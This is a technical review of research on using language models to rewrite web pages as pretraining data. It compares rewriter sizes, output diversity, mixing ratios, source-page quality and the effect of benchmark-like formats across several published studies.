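Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Turning a page into a math problem is a short, well-defined task. Guided rewriting, the freer prompt from Nguyen and colleagues, is harder for the model, and with it the best rewriter size rose from 1B to 4B. The model families differ too, since a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters may be a better rewriter than a Llama model of the same size. Kang and colleagues also trained on only 5 billion tokens, at most 20 percent of them rewrites, and measured loss on unseen text instead of test accuracy.

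Some of the differences are small enough to be noise. When Niklaus and colleagues repeated some runs with different random seeds, scores typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and the four Gemma rewriters from 1B up are only 0.6 points apart on the math prompt. Rewriter size also made little difference when the trained model was larger. At 6.2 billion parameters, a model trained on the 12B rewriter's data scored only 0.2 points higher than one trained on the 1B rewriter's.

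Nguyen and colleagues chose a 70-billion-parameter rewriter because they reasoned that their prompt relies on the model's knowledge and reasoning, not because they had compared it with other models. Yu and Xiong later ran the same prompt with Qwen3-4B, which is about one-eighteenth the size, and trained a 400-million-parameter model on the result. It scored 0.199 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.201 for the 70B model's rewrites and 0.190 for filtered web text alone. The smaller rewriter produced more than three-quarters of the gain, even though the 70B model's rewrites came from a separate pool of pages and so added more new material.

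This evidence doesn't show whether larger rewriters produce more or less varied text, and the researchers' guesses conflict. Kang and colleagues name output diversity as one possible reason the 70B model didn't help, while the DatologyAI team suggests that larger models probably offer more diverse content. The DatologyAI team also notes that the field still needs metrics for the repetition a rewriter builds into its data. None of the four projects reports n-gram counts for several sizes of one model family with the same prompt, and the opening counts from Niklaus and colleagues cover only models of roughly 1 billion parameters.

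Comparisons across model families suggest that a rewriter's general ability isn't the most important factor. DatologyAI gave one prompt to four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. OLMo 2 was the weakest on standard tests, at 59.6 percent, yet models trained on its rewrites scored highest, at 49.9 percent. Phi-4 was the strongest, at 66.6 percent, and models trained on its rewrites scored 49.5 percent. Models trained on the four sets of rewrites scored within one point of each other. What a developer tuned the rewriter to do, as with Smol-Rewrite, may matter more.

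### Ways to keep the output varied

Since a rewriter can't see its other outputs, the variety has to come from outside the model. The simplest method is to use several output formats, as in FinePhrase and Nemotron-CC. Each format still has a template, but each template covers a smaller share of the corpus. The gain in n-gram entropy is easy to calculate. If template n-grams make up a share s of the text and the pipeline divides them evenly among k templates with no n-grams in common, entropy rises by

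s · log₂ k

In the earlier example of a thousand classified ads, template bigrams made up 60 percent of the text. Using four templates instead of one would add 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 bits and raise the effective number of bigrams from about 160 to about 360. Going from four templates to eight would add only another 0.6 bits.

Formats don't suit every page, however. The Williams page had little material for a math prompt, and the tutorial version is introduced as a "step-by-step tutorial" even though it's a short biography. The table lists some of the architect's clients under a single heading with no other information about them. Some of the difference in wording between these versions comes from forcing the page into an unsuitable format. A pipeline could choose a format to match each page, but this would add a classification step.

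Choosing a random persona or audience for each page produces text in more registers than a few fixed prompts can. Youtu-VL's developers did this, and Kang and colleagues varied the target audience of their generated textbooks. Nguyen and colleagues propose combining styles, formats and skills in the prompt as future work. The random choice happens in the pipeline's code, so it works even though telling the model to be diverse doesn't.

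Using several rewriters would make each one's repeated patterns less common. If the FinePhrase audit pooled equal numbers of outputs from all six models, Qwen 3's most common opening would fall from 76 percent of its own outputs to about 13 percent of the pool, as long as the other models didn't use it too. DatologyAI found that four different model families produced almost equally good data, which suggests that mixing rewriters would lower quality very little. The Olmo 3 experiment offers indirect support, since the version that learned from more sources recovered some of the variety in its answers. However, none of these teams reports testing a mixture of rewriters directly.

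Looser sampling has had little effect on the trained model's test score so far. When Yu and Xiong raised top-p from 0.9 to 0.96 with Qwen3-4B as the rewriter, the score rose from 0.1985 to 0.2004. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced it to 0.1974. They attribute the small gain from a higher top-p to greater diversity, but they did not measure the diversity of the rewrites.

### Training a rewriter to stay faithful

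Yu and Xiong's own remedy is to train the rewriter with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. They started from two existing models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and about 41,000 web pages. The rewriter produces eight versions of each page, and training favors the versions that score above the group's average. A small penalty keeps the rewriter close to the model it started from. The reward has four parts:

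reward = 3 × quality gain + meaning + structure + length

- Quality gain is the rewrite's score minus the original's, on a scale up to 5, from a model called DataMan that judges coherence, focus and similar criteria.
- Meaning is 1 if BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts, is at least 0.65, and otherwise 0.
- Structure is 1 if another language model judges that the rewrite keeps the original's format, such as a bulleted list or plain paragraphs.
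- Length is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the original.

One extra point of quality earns as much reward as passing all three faithfulness checks. A rewrite that lifts a page from 2 to 3 and stays faithful earns 3 + 3 = 6, the same as one that lifts it from 2 to 4 and fails all three checks. The rewriter learned to improve quality while staying faithful, since the quality, meaning and structure rewards all rose during training. When the team removed the three faithfulness rewards, quality rose sharply and faithfulness fell sharply. A model trained on those rewrites scored 0.195, compared with 0.217 for the full method.

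The choice of quality score also affects uniformity. When Yu and Xiong replaced DataMan with DCLM's bigram classifier, the rewriter learned to write everything in an academic tone, because that tone raised the score. A pipeline that only filters rewrites with such a classifier may favor the same tone, but less strongly.

Their method preserves the mix of formats better than prompting alone. The team sorted 30,000 originals and rewrites into plain text, Markdown, blog or forum posts, and other formats. Prompting alone tended to turn Markdown into plain text, and training without the structure reward produced too much Markdown. The full method came closest to the original mix and to the original spread of lengths. It also takes less compute, since training the smaller model and using it to rewrite 72 billion tokens took 727 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, against 63,360 hours for the 70B rewriter.

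But the paper has no n-gram counts or entropy, and none of the four rewards compares one page's rewrite with another's. If every rewrite opened with the same sentence, the reward would hardly change. Yu and Xiong report that they saw no repeated formatting or reduced diversity in the many examples they read, but reading examples is a poor way to spot a phrase that recurs across millions of pages.

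Their samples show how this could happen. On one source page, someone answers a programming question in a job interview with "i THINK since FF is 1111 1111", and the rewrite begins "Consider the binary representation of 0xFF". The quality classifier ranked the original above only 5 percent of pages and the rewrite above 98 percent. Another page is a clumsy notice about the model Kate Upton and the September 2013 issue of *Elle*. In the rewrite, Upton "graces the cover", "embodying the essence" of the headline, and neither phrase is in the original. Both rewrites are accurate and easier to read, but they replace each writer's awkward wording with stock phrases, and the meaning and structure rewards can't detect that loss.

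A fifth reward could favor n-grams that are rare in the rewriter's recent output. But the rewriter could earn this reward by inventing names or making typos, so the reward would need a check that the unusual words come from the source page.

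## Does training on rewritten text beat training on filtered originals?

Training on a mix of rewrites and original text usually beats training on filtered originals. Training on rewrites alone usually doesn't, although a specially trained rewriter can be an exception. Developers can also add more good web pages if they can still find them, but the few direct tests suggest that adding rewrites helps about as much as doubling the pool of pages. Nearly all of these tests use models with at most 7 billion parameters and at most 300 billion training tokens, far fewer than the 17 trillion tokens that the largest Trinity model was trained on, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*.

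### Rewrites alone, in a mix, and against a larger pool

Nguyen and colleagues call their rewriting method REWIRE. Their main test compares the three responses to a shortage of good text: repeating the best originals, loosening the filter and adding rewrites. They also filtered a pool twice as large to show how much additional good pages would help. All models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, from 28.8 billion for 1B models to 138 billion for 7B models.

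The score is an average over 22 tests from the DCLM benchmark, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers.

| Training text | 1B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of originals | 0.289 | 0.362 | 0.420 |
| Top 20% of originals | 0.282 | 0.363 | not reported |
| Top 10% of rewrites, alone | 0.270 | 0.317 | not reported |
| Top 10% of originals and of rewrites, half each | 0.299 | 0.364 | 0.445 |
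| The same two sets, 60% originals and 40% rewrites | not reported | 0.375 | not reported |
| Top 10% of originals from a pool twice as large | 0.294 | 0.369 | 0.425 |

Training on rewrites alone did worst, and the gap to filtered originals grew from 1.9 points at 1B to 4.5 points at 3B (a point here is 0.01). The half-and-half mix beat the originals at all three sizes, but by only 0.2 points at 3B. The paper's abstract reports a 1.3-point gain at 3B, which comes from the 60/40 mix.

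The two rows with extra original text help explain the gain. Loosening the filter to the top 20 percent doubled the number of distinct tokens, just as the rewrites did, yet the score fell at 1B and hardly changed at 3B. So the mix's advantage can't come only from having more distinct text; the added text also has to be good. Top-scoring pages from the larger pool are both distinct and good, and they helped at every size. The half-and-half mix beat them by 0.5 points at 1B and 2.0 at 7B but trailed them by 0.5 at 3B. When the team trained the 7B model for twice as long, the mix's lead over the larger pool shrank to 0.5 points.

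The 7B model trained on the mix scored 0.543 on a set of knowledge tests, against 0.513 for the one trained on originals. Some of that gain may come from the rewriter's own training rather than only from the web pages, because the REWIRE prompt lets the rewriter add information.

Yu and Xiong later trained their own models on the same kind of mix, half filtered originals and half rewrites, and scored them on almost the same tests.

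| Training text | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered originals | 0.286 | 0.354 |
| Mix with Wikipedia-style rewrites, as in WRAP | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Mix with REWIRE's rewrites | 0.290 | 0.356 |
| Mix with rewrites from Yu and Xiong's trained 1B rewriter | 0.297 | 0.367 |

REWIRE's rewrites still helped, but by less than half a point. At the larger size, the gain matches the 0.2 points that Nguyen and colleagues found for a half-and-half mix. Loosening the filter hurt again, lowering the 1.4B model's score to 0.271. The Wikipedia-style rewrites did worse than no rewrites, and Yu and Xiong suggest that limited diversity is part of the reason. Their method did best, and its lead over filtered originals at 2.8B grew from 1.3 to 1.7 points when they extended training from 56 billion to 85 billion tokens. They also report beating filtered originals from a pool four times as large.

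Their rewrites beat filtered originals even without any original text mixed in, though adding original text worked better still. This contradicts the REWIRE result, probably because their rewriter produces many more high-scoring documents. The top tenth of its output scores above 0.2 on DCLM's quality classifier, while the threshold for the best competing rewriter was about 0.03.

### What a model loses without original text

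Niklaus and colleagues tested rewrites in each of the four FinePhrase formats, both alone and mixed half and half with original educational pages. A 1-billion-parameter model produced the rewrites from FineWeb pages that a classifier had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value.

| Format | Rewrites alone | Half rewrites, half originals |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
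| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixing in original text raised the score for every format, by 2.0 points for tutorials but only 0.1 for math problems, which is within the noise. Whether rewrites alone beat originals depends on which originals they are compared with. The unrewritten educational pages scored 11.82, lower than any figure in the table. DCLM's filtered text scored 13.77, and only the math problems beat it without original text mixed in.

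Models trained only on rewrites mostly did worse than models trained on the original educational pages on two tests of common sense. HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of a description of an everyday scene, and PIQA asks about the physical world, such as which of two household methods would work. On HellaSwag, models trained on the original pages scored 7.51, those trained on rewrites alone scored between 6.05 and 6.99 depending on the format, and those trained on the mixes scored between 7.38 and 7.71. On PIQA, three of the four formats scored below the original pages, and mixing again made up the loss. These results fit the idea that encyclopedic prose, tables and FAQs leave out much of how people describe ordinary life.

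This recovery in common sense is consistent, but it accounts for only a small part of the average gain from mixing. Niklaus and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gain mainly to it. In their results for tutorials, about half of the 2.0-point gain came from one reading test, SQuAD v2, where the score rose from 33.9 to 45.5. HellaSwag, PIQA and a third commonsense test together contributed about 0.2 points.

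Filtering can cause the same weakness. Models trained on the mixes score below DCLM's 9.25 on HellaSwag, but so do models trained on the original educational pages. Models trained on the FineWeb pages with the lowest educational ratings scored 8.95 on that test, well above those trained on highly rated pages, although they did far worse overall. Replacing half of the DCLM text with tutorials made from DCLM pages lowered HellaSwag only from 9.25 to 9.16 and raised PIQA slightly. On these two tests, choosing only educational pages lowered scores more than rewriting half of the training text did.

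### Why the best mixing ratio is 30 percent in one study and 60 to 80 in another

Niklaus and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten text in steps of 10 percentage points, using SmolLM2 as the rewriter and averaging over the four formats. The score was 11.82 with the educational pages alone, 15.1 with 10 percent rewritten text, 16.4 with 50 percent, 16.8 with both 60 and 80 percent, and 16.7 with 90 percent. Repeated runs differ by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the scores level off at around 50 percent, with no clear peak. Replacing the first 10 percent of the educational pages with rewrites produced about two-thirds of the largest gain.

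Kang and colleagues recommend a much lower share of rewritten text. They trained about 400 models with 200 million to 1 billion parameters on 1 to 50 billion tokens, and varied the share from 0 to 100 percent. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the best share was about 30 percent at every scale. For question-and-answer rewrites, it fell from about 50 percent in the smallest runs toward 30 percent in the largest. They tested no shares between 20 and 50 percent in this search, so the 30 percent figure must be an estimate between those points. In separate runs, shares of 33 and 67 percent gave similar results for both kinds of rewrite, so the two teams disagree less than their recommendations suggest.

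The remaining gap probably has several causes, and the first is how each team measured success. Kang and colleagues used validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. To do well on it, a model needs to have been trained on ordinary human writing, including its odd formatting. Niklaus and colleagues used tests made up largely of questions, which FAQs and worked problems prepare a model for. Kang and colleagues list the lack of such tests as a limitation.

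An experiment with WRAP supports this explanation. Maini and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on question-and-answer rewrites, with and without the original pages. Including the originals barely changed the average over eight general tests, which was 48.4 with them and 48.2 without. But the models trained without the originals were much worse at predicting many kinds of human-written text.

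The two studies also mixed in different original text. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered Common Crawl, which is messy but broad, and a wide range of text helps a model predict many kinds of writing. The originals in the FinePhrase experiments were a narrow set of educational pages that scored lower than DCLM, so replacing most of them did little harm. The rewriters and prompts differed too. Kang and colleagues generated encyclopedia-style articles and question-and-answer pairs, while FinePhrase used its own four formats.

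Some evidence doesn't fit the explanation based on measurement. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), perplexity on human text kept improving as the share of synthetic text rose, while scores on most question-answering tests peaked at an intermediate share. If validation loss favored original text, we would expect the reverse. But the synthetic documents in that paper don't seem to come from a stronger model, so training on them may improve question answering less than training on FinePhrase's does.

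The same work suggests that larger models benefit from a larger share of synthetic text. In runs of a trillion tokens, the best share was about 12.5 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and about 25 percent for a 6-billion one, the highest share tried for the larger model. Kang and colleagues found the opposite trend for question-and-answer rewrites. Other results fall between the two recommendations. Nguyen and colleagues' 3B model scored better with 40 percent than with 50. At 1.4B, Yu and Xiong found that half and two-thirds worked about equally well and three-quarters worked worse, probably because they had to include lower-scoring rewrites to reach it. At full scale, the rewritten web text made for the Trinity models would be about a third of their training mix if the developers used all of it.

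### Rewriting good pages and rewriting poor ones

Rewriting could add the most training text if it worked on pages that filters reject. Niklaus and colleagues tested this by rewriting FineWeb pages as tutorials, comparing pages rated 4 or 5 for educational value with pages rated 0 or 1. They mixed each set of tutorials in equal parts with one of three kinds of original text.

| Original text in the mix | Original text alone | With tutorials from educational pages | With tutorials from low-rated pages |
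|---|---|---|---|
| Educational FineWeb pages | 11.82 | 14.30 | 12.99 |
| DCLM | 13.77 | 14.32 | 12.62 |
| Low-rated FineWeb pages | 8.83 | 13.61 | 9.63 |

The team emphasizes that replacing half of the educational pages with low-rated pages rewritten as tutorials raised the score by 1.2 points, even though the model read less good original text. But replacing half of DCLM with the same tutorials lowered the score by about 1.2 points. Rewritten low-rated pages can therefore improve a mediocre training set and damage a better one.

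How much a low-rated source hurts the score also depends on the prompt. With the 1-billion-parameter rewriter and educational pages in the other half of the mix, FAQs scored about the same from educational sources (14.45) as from low-rated ones (14.39). For tutorials, the gap was 1.3 points. An FAQ may be easier to write from a page with little content because the rewriter can choose which questions to ask, while a tutorial needs steps that many pages don't contain.

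Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, ran a similar comparison in Portuguese. They took models trained mostly on English and continued pretraining them on Portuguese web text. They used two sets of 10 billion tokens each, one from pages that scored high for educational or scientific content and one from pages that scored low. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote every page in the four WRAP styles. The team scored the trained models on 44 Portuguese tests, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

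Adding rewrites of the good pages raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by about 3.4 points after 30 billion training tokens, while adding rewrites of the poor pages raised it by about 0.5. The gain from the good pages shrinks to 2.5 points when comparing each model's best checkpoint, because the model without rewrites peaked earlier and then declined slightly. FinePhrase's tutorials show the same pattern when the rewrites and the originals come from the same pages, with a gain of 2.5 points for educational pages and 0.8 for low-rated ones.

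Almeida and colleagues conclude that rewriting helps more when the source text is good, and that it can't replace filtering. They acknowledge that their design leaves room for doubt, because the models given rewrites trained on about 40 billion distinct tokens, while the others trained repeatedly on the same 10 billion. They argue that if distinct tokens alone explained the gain, it would have been similar for good and poor pages. But extra text from good pages is probably more useful than extra text from poor pages, whether or not a model rewrote it. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the pattern disappeared at 1.1 billion parameters, where the model trained on poor pages without rewriting tied for the best score, at 15.1.

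The 7B model trained on good pages also scored lower on general knowledge questions with rewrites (44.8) than without them (48.2). Rewriting may have distorted some of the facts, as it did on the intercooler page.

REWIRE seems to contradict the Portuguese result, since about 82 percent of the rewrites in its mix came from pages that the filter would have rejected. The results probably differ because Nguyen and colleagues rewrote everything and then kept only the best tenth of the rewrites. A page's original quality score only weakly predicts the score of its rewrite (rank correlation 0.18), so filtering afterward finds usable text that filtering beforehand would miss. Yu and Xiong also filtered after rewriting, and they kept 77 percent of their method's gain when they used only rewrites of pages that had failed the original filter. Neither Almeida and colleagues nor the FinePhrase experiments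 filtered after rewriting, as far as their descriptions show.

### What changed after WRAP

The best-known claim about rewriting comes from WRAP, which reported that it makes pretraining about three times faster, meaning that models reach the same performance with about a third of the training. In 2024, Maini and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on Google's C4 web corpus. A model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 averaged 47.4 percent on eight general tests, and doubling the amount of C4 left the average at 47.3 percent. Adding rewrites of the 85 billion tokens instead raised it to 49.4 percent. A model trained only on the rewrites also averaged 49.4 percent.

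C4 is a weak baseline by current standards because its developers cleaned it with rules rather than a quality classifier, though the comparison was reasonable for its time. When later teams compared rewrites with the best-scoring tenth of a large crawl, the plain Wikipedia-style rewrites lost most of their advantage. A mix with such rewrites scored below filtered originals at both of the larger sizes that Yu and Xiong tested. Nguyen and colleagues found a small loss at 1B and a gain of 0.6 points at 3B with the better mixing ratio. In the FinePhrase comparison, the Wikipedia prompt scored 13.14 and DCLM scored 13.77.

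Large speed-ups still appear when the originals are noisy. Kang and colleagues report that training on a mix with one-third rewrites reached the same validation loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger training budgets, but their baseline was unfiltered Common Crawl. A developer who already filters carefully should expect a much smaller speed-up.

Rewriting also takes less computing time than it used to. Maini and colleagues estimated that generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 hours on NVIDIA's A100 chips, roughly four times as long as training one of their 1.3B models. They noted that developers can reuse the rewrites for many models. With a smaller rewriter and newer H100 chips, Niklaus and colleagues generated FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours. So the gain over good originals is smaller than WRAP suggested, but producing the rewrites takes far fewer chip-hours per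 token.

### Formats that resemble the test

A model that has only been pretrained answers test questions by continuing the text. To answer a multiple-choice question, it must have learned both the relevant fact and that a question and a list of options are normally followed by one of those options. A model trained on few such lists may choose badly even if it has learned the fact. Question-and-answer rewrites provide thousands of examples of this format, so they can raise test scores without adding knowledge or improving the model's other abilities.

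NVIDIA's question-and-answer data follows each web page with questions about it, some of them multiple-choice. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on this data, and it scored 0.380 on MMLU, a four-option exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. A model trained on filtered originals scored 0.251, about the level of random guessing. But the two models' averages over the 22 DCLM tests were almost identical, at 0.363 and 0.362. With 1-billion-parameter models, the question-and-answer data raised the MMLU score from 0.266 to 0.299 but slightly lowered the average.

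Yu and Xiong got a more favorable result with a 400-million-parameter model trained on similar data from a much larger rewriter. The average score rose from 0.189 to 0.208. Reading comprehension doubled from 0.056 to 0.112 and world knowledge rose from 0.177 to 0.230, but commonsense reasoning fell from 0.270 to 0.241. Yu and Xiong suspect that much of the gain comes from facts the rewriter learned in its own training. That would be a real improvement in knowledge, but it wouldn't show that rewriting made better use of the web pages.

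The early WRAP results have the same weakness. On five tests of specialized knowledge, models trained on a mix with question-and-answer rewrites averaged 45.0 percent, and models trained on a mix with Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 40.8. About three-quarters of that gap comes from one test, PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, where the question-and-answer mix led to a score of 62.2 and the Wikipedia-style mix to 46.2.

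FinePhrase's best results also depend heavily on a test that resembles its training text. The table format ends with a question answerable from the table, much as SQuAD v2 asks questions answerable from a passage. With SmolLM2 as the rewriter, the table format beat DCLM by 18.7 points on SQuAD v2, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the overall average. On HellaSwag, the table format scored 7.66 against DCLM's 9.25. Niklaus and colleagues warn readers to separate data quality from "benchmark-format alignment", though their headline averages combine the two.

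Copied test questions would be a more serious problem, and the team checked for them by looking for 10-grams that also occur in the tests. The structured rewrites had about 735 matching documents per billion tokens, fewer than the 841 in the educational pages they came from, so copying probably doesn't explain FinePhrase's gains. REWIRE's public data had about 1,900, compared with 365 for DCLM, and more than a third of its matches were with HellaSwag, which is also one of the DCLM tests. Shared 10-grams can be ordinary phrases, so the matches don't prove leakage, but they are a reason for some caution about REWIRE's small gains.

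Practice with the question-and-answer format has some value because people do ask language models questions. But developers normally fine-tune models on questions and answers after pretraining, so even a model pretrained only on original text learns the format. The main comparisons in all of this work test models before that step. Fine-tuning both models on the same examples and retesting them would show how much of the advantage remains.

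## Do the shrinking gains from rewritten data come from its lower diversity?

Low diversity is probably part of the reason, but no published experiment has isolated its effect for rewritten web text. Models trained on single-style rewrites tend to pull ahead of models trained on original text early on, then stop widening their lead. Models trained on rewrites in many styles keep gaining for longer. In the main comparison, though, the many-style rewrites also came from better source pages, and several other explanations fit the results.

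### Training curves for one style and for many

The main evidence comes from *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (August 2025), which presents the DatologyAI team's own rewriting recipe, BeyondWeb. The team trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In each training mixture, 60 percent of the tokens came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, and 40 percent were synthetic. The team trained the 1B model on a trillion tokens, about 50 times the common rule of thumb for its size, and the other two on 180 billion each. The scores are average accuracies (in percent) on 14 standard tests.

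| Training text | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama alone | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| With question-and-answer rewrites, as in WRAP | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| With Cosmopedia, textbook-style text written from topics | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| With NVIDIA's rewrites of high-scoring pages | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The team also plotted each mixture's lead over RedPajama during training. The lead from question-and-answer rewrites rose early and then leveled off, most clearly in the larger models. BeyondWeb's lead kept growing at all three sizes. In the trillion-token run, the models trained on the other synthetic datasets began to overfit and lose ground, while BeyondWeb's lead was still growing.

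Lower diversity would explain the shrinking gains well. A model quickly learns the patterns that a single prompt imposes, so further rewrites in that style teach it less and less, while a new style gives it something else to learn. The final scores fit this explanation, because they rise roughly with the number of styles. NVIDIA's rewrites, which include multiple-choice, yes/no and open-ended questions among other formats, score between the single-style datasets and BeyondWeb.

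The results on individual tests also fit. At 8B, adding question-and-answer rewrites raised the score on eight tests, left two unchanged and lowered four, including the commonsense tests HellaSwag and PIQA. Adding BeyondWeb raised the scores on all 14.

### What else differed between the datasets

These datasets differ in source quality as well as in number of styles. The question-and-answer rewrites came from lightly filtered pages in RedPajama, the same corpus as the rest of the mixture. NVIDIA rewrote pages that had scored well with quality classifiers, and DatologyAI rewrote a high-quality subset of DCLM. The ranking by number of styles is therefore also roughly a ranking by source quality, and the better datasets may have added facts that RedPajama lacks.

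Cosmopedia contains only about 27 billion tokens, so filling the synthetic share took about 2.7 passes through it in the 180-billion-token runs and about 15 in the trillion-token run. Its gains might have leveled off simply because the model trained on the same text repeatedly.

DatologyAI's paper lists the kinds of rewriting used in BeyondWeb, such as changing a page's format, making its tone more instructive and packing its information more densely. It doesn't include the prompts, so other researchers can't rerun the recipe or count its styles. DatologyAI also sells data curation, which gives it a commercial interest in the results. The paper reports no n-gram counts or entropy for any of the datasets. "Many-style" therefore describes how the company made the text, and nobody has published a measurement of how much more varied that text is.

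### Repeated facts

A rewrite restates an existing page, so a model may learn fewer and fewer new facts as it trains on more rewrites. DatologyAI's team ran shorter experiments that bear on this. Each run trained a 1B model on 20 billion tokens. In most runs, half of those tokens came from the same set of good RedPajama pages, and only the other half changed.

| Other half of the training text | Average accuracy (%) |
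|---|---|
| The same good text again | 45.5 |
| Random RedPajama pages | 45.6 |
| More good original text | 46.2 |
| Continuations written by a model | 46.2 |
| Summaries of the good pages | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1 |
| Rewrites of random RedPajama pages | 48.6 |
| Rewrites of the same good pages | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

The runs with more original text and with continuations had a slightly different design, in which the team kept only half of every paragraph and then added either the missing half or a continuation by Llama 3.1 8B. The continuations helped as much as the original text, but Llama was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and its continuations may have added facts from that training.

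Adding new original text raised the score by 0.7 points compared with repeating the old text, while adding rewrites of the old text raised it by 3.7. Rewrites of good pages already in the mixture did slightly better than rewrites of new, lower-quality pages. At this scale, repeating facts in a new form seems to do little harm. BeyondWeb scored a further 1.2 points above the simple rewrites. Both apparently used the same good pages, so the main difference is the prompts, although BeyondWeb's prompts may be better as well as more varied.

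These runs were only a fiftieth as long as the trillion-token run, so they say more about the early gain than about the later plateau. Repetition costs more in long runs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, which came from three different sources:

- **Repetition:** 10 billion tokens of web text, read 20 times.
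- **Synthetic text:** the same 10 billion tokens, read 12.5 times, plus 75 billion tokens of new documents written by a model that had trained on those same tokens.
- **New web text:** 200 billion distinct tokens.

The model that repeated its text averaged 47.7 percent on six question-answering tests. Synthetic documents added 2.3 points and new web text added 5.5. In trillion-token runs that started from 50 billion distinct tokens, synthetic documents again provided about half the gain from new web text, 48 percent for the 3B model and 58 percent for the 6B model. So a fixed pool of facts seems to limit what synthetic text can add, even when the text varies.

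In the 200-billion-token run, Yang and colleagues found the reverse of the pattern for question-and-answer rewrites. The model trained with synthetic documents started out behind the one that repeated web text and later overtook it. Their synthesizer was not instruction-tuned and used no prompt, but learned to write a document related to a given one. Its output reads like ordinary web pages, errors included, so it was no cleaner than web text and no closer in format to the tests. This suggests that the early gain from ordinary rewrites comes largely from format and cleanliness, and that a later gain depends on text that still has something new in it.

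### Familiar formats

A model may need only a limited amount of question-and-answer text to learn how test questions work. After that, more of it would add little, however varied its wording. DatologyAI's team tested part of this idea by raising the share of human-written conversational pages, such as FAQs, question forums and transcripts, in a RedPajama training set. The score rose from 43.2 percent at the natural share of 3.7 percent to 43.5 at 10 percent, 44.0 at 20 percent and 44.1 at 50 percent. Most of the gain came by 20 percent.

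This shows that the benefit of a format can run out as its share rises, but not that it runs out over a long training run, because every model in the test read 20 billion tokens. The effect was less than a point, much smaller than the gains from rewriting, so format can't explain all of those gains.

Format could also explain part of BeyondWeb's lasting lead. At 8B, its largest gains over RedPajama were on the two sets of school science questions in ARC (16.8 and 13.4 points) and on reading passages from middle-school English exams (12.8 points). A recipe with many styles covers more test formats, so its advantage might come from training the model on more of those formats. That would look the same as an advantage from variety in general on these curves.

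### Cleaner text

Rewriting removes leftover menus, broken sentences and spam, but it can clean each page only once. If this cleaning produced most of the gain, the lead of rewritten text over original text would appear early and then stay flat, which is roughly what happened with the question-and-answer rewrites. The lead would also be smaller against well-filtered originals, and the larger speed-ups from rewriting come from comparisons with noisy text.

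The short runs contain some evidence against this explanation. If cleaning mattered most, messy pages should benefit more from rewriting than good ones, but rewriting raised the score by 3.0 points for the random RedPajama pages and 3.7 for the good pages. The random pages were not necessarily very messy, and each figure seems to come from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that rewriting helps in some way beyond cleaning.

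### Rearranging facts and rephrasing them

Experiments with small collections of documents can separate variety of wording from variety of content more easily, because a model can rewrite each document hundreds of times. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph for this purpose. GPT-4 first lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and ideas, and then explains how two or three of them relate in that document. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs, so GPT-4 can write about many different relationships.

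*Continually self-improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes a collection of 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 expanded it to 455 million tokens, and Llama 3 8B continued its pretraining on the result. The model's accuracy on questions about the books, without access to them, rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Over most of that range, each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points. For comparison, GPT-4 also rephrased the books repeatedly with three prompts, for easy, medium and hard versions. Training on those rephrasings improved accuracy much more slowly.

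The thesis attributes this to the lack of diversity in paraphrasing, but the results don't quite show that rephrasing stops working. The rephrased text only went up to 38 million tokens, about 29 times the size of the books, because the gap to EntiGraph was already clear. EntiGraph's text reached 350 times their size. Rephrasing's curve was flatter, but nobody extended it far enough to see whether it levels off.

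Tang and colleagues did scale up plain rephrasing, to 120 million tokens, for the 200 short Wikipedia passages they used to test knowledge injection. That is about 4,000 times the size of the passages. A model trained only on these rephrasings answered 86.9 percent of the questions, while the same model without that training got 91.4 percent when it could read the passages. Rephrasing can therefore teach a model a few short passages very well. Its limits probably appear sooner with long books, because questions about them more often require connecting facts from different places.

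Their results for EntiGraph's collection of books also raise doubts about early saturation. They compared training on questions and answers alone with training on their own mixture of seven formats, using the same model to write both sets of text. Going from 27 million to 455 million tokens raised the question-and-answer model from 47.5 to 52.3 percent and the seven-format model from 52.3 to 57.0 percent, a gain of about 4.8 points for each. The seven-format model scored higher throughout, but the question-and-answer model didn't level off any sooner.

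The thesis also tested whether the difference between EntiGraph and rephrasing lies in the wording. It measured what share of the n-grams in each kind of synthetic text also occurs in the source document:

| Text | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph | 23.40% | 3.66% | 0.24% | 0.00% |
| Rephrasing | 21.35% | 3.04% | 0.51% | 0.22% |

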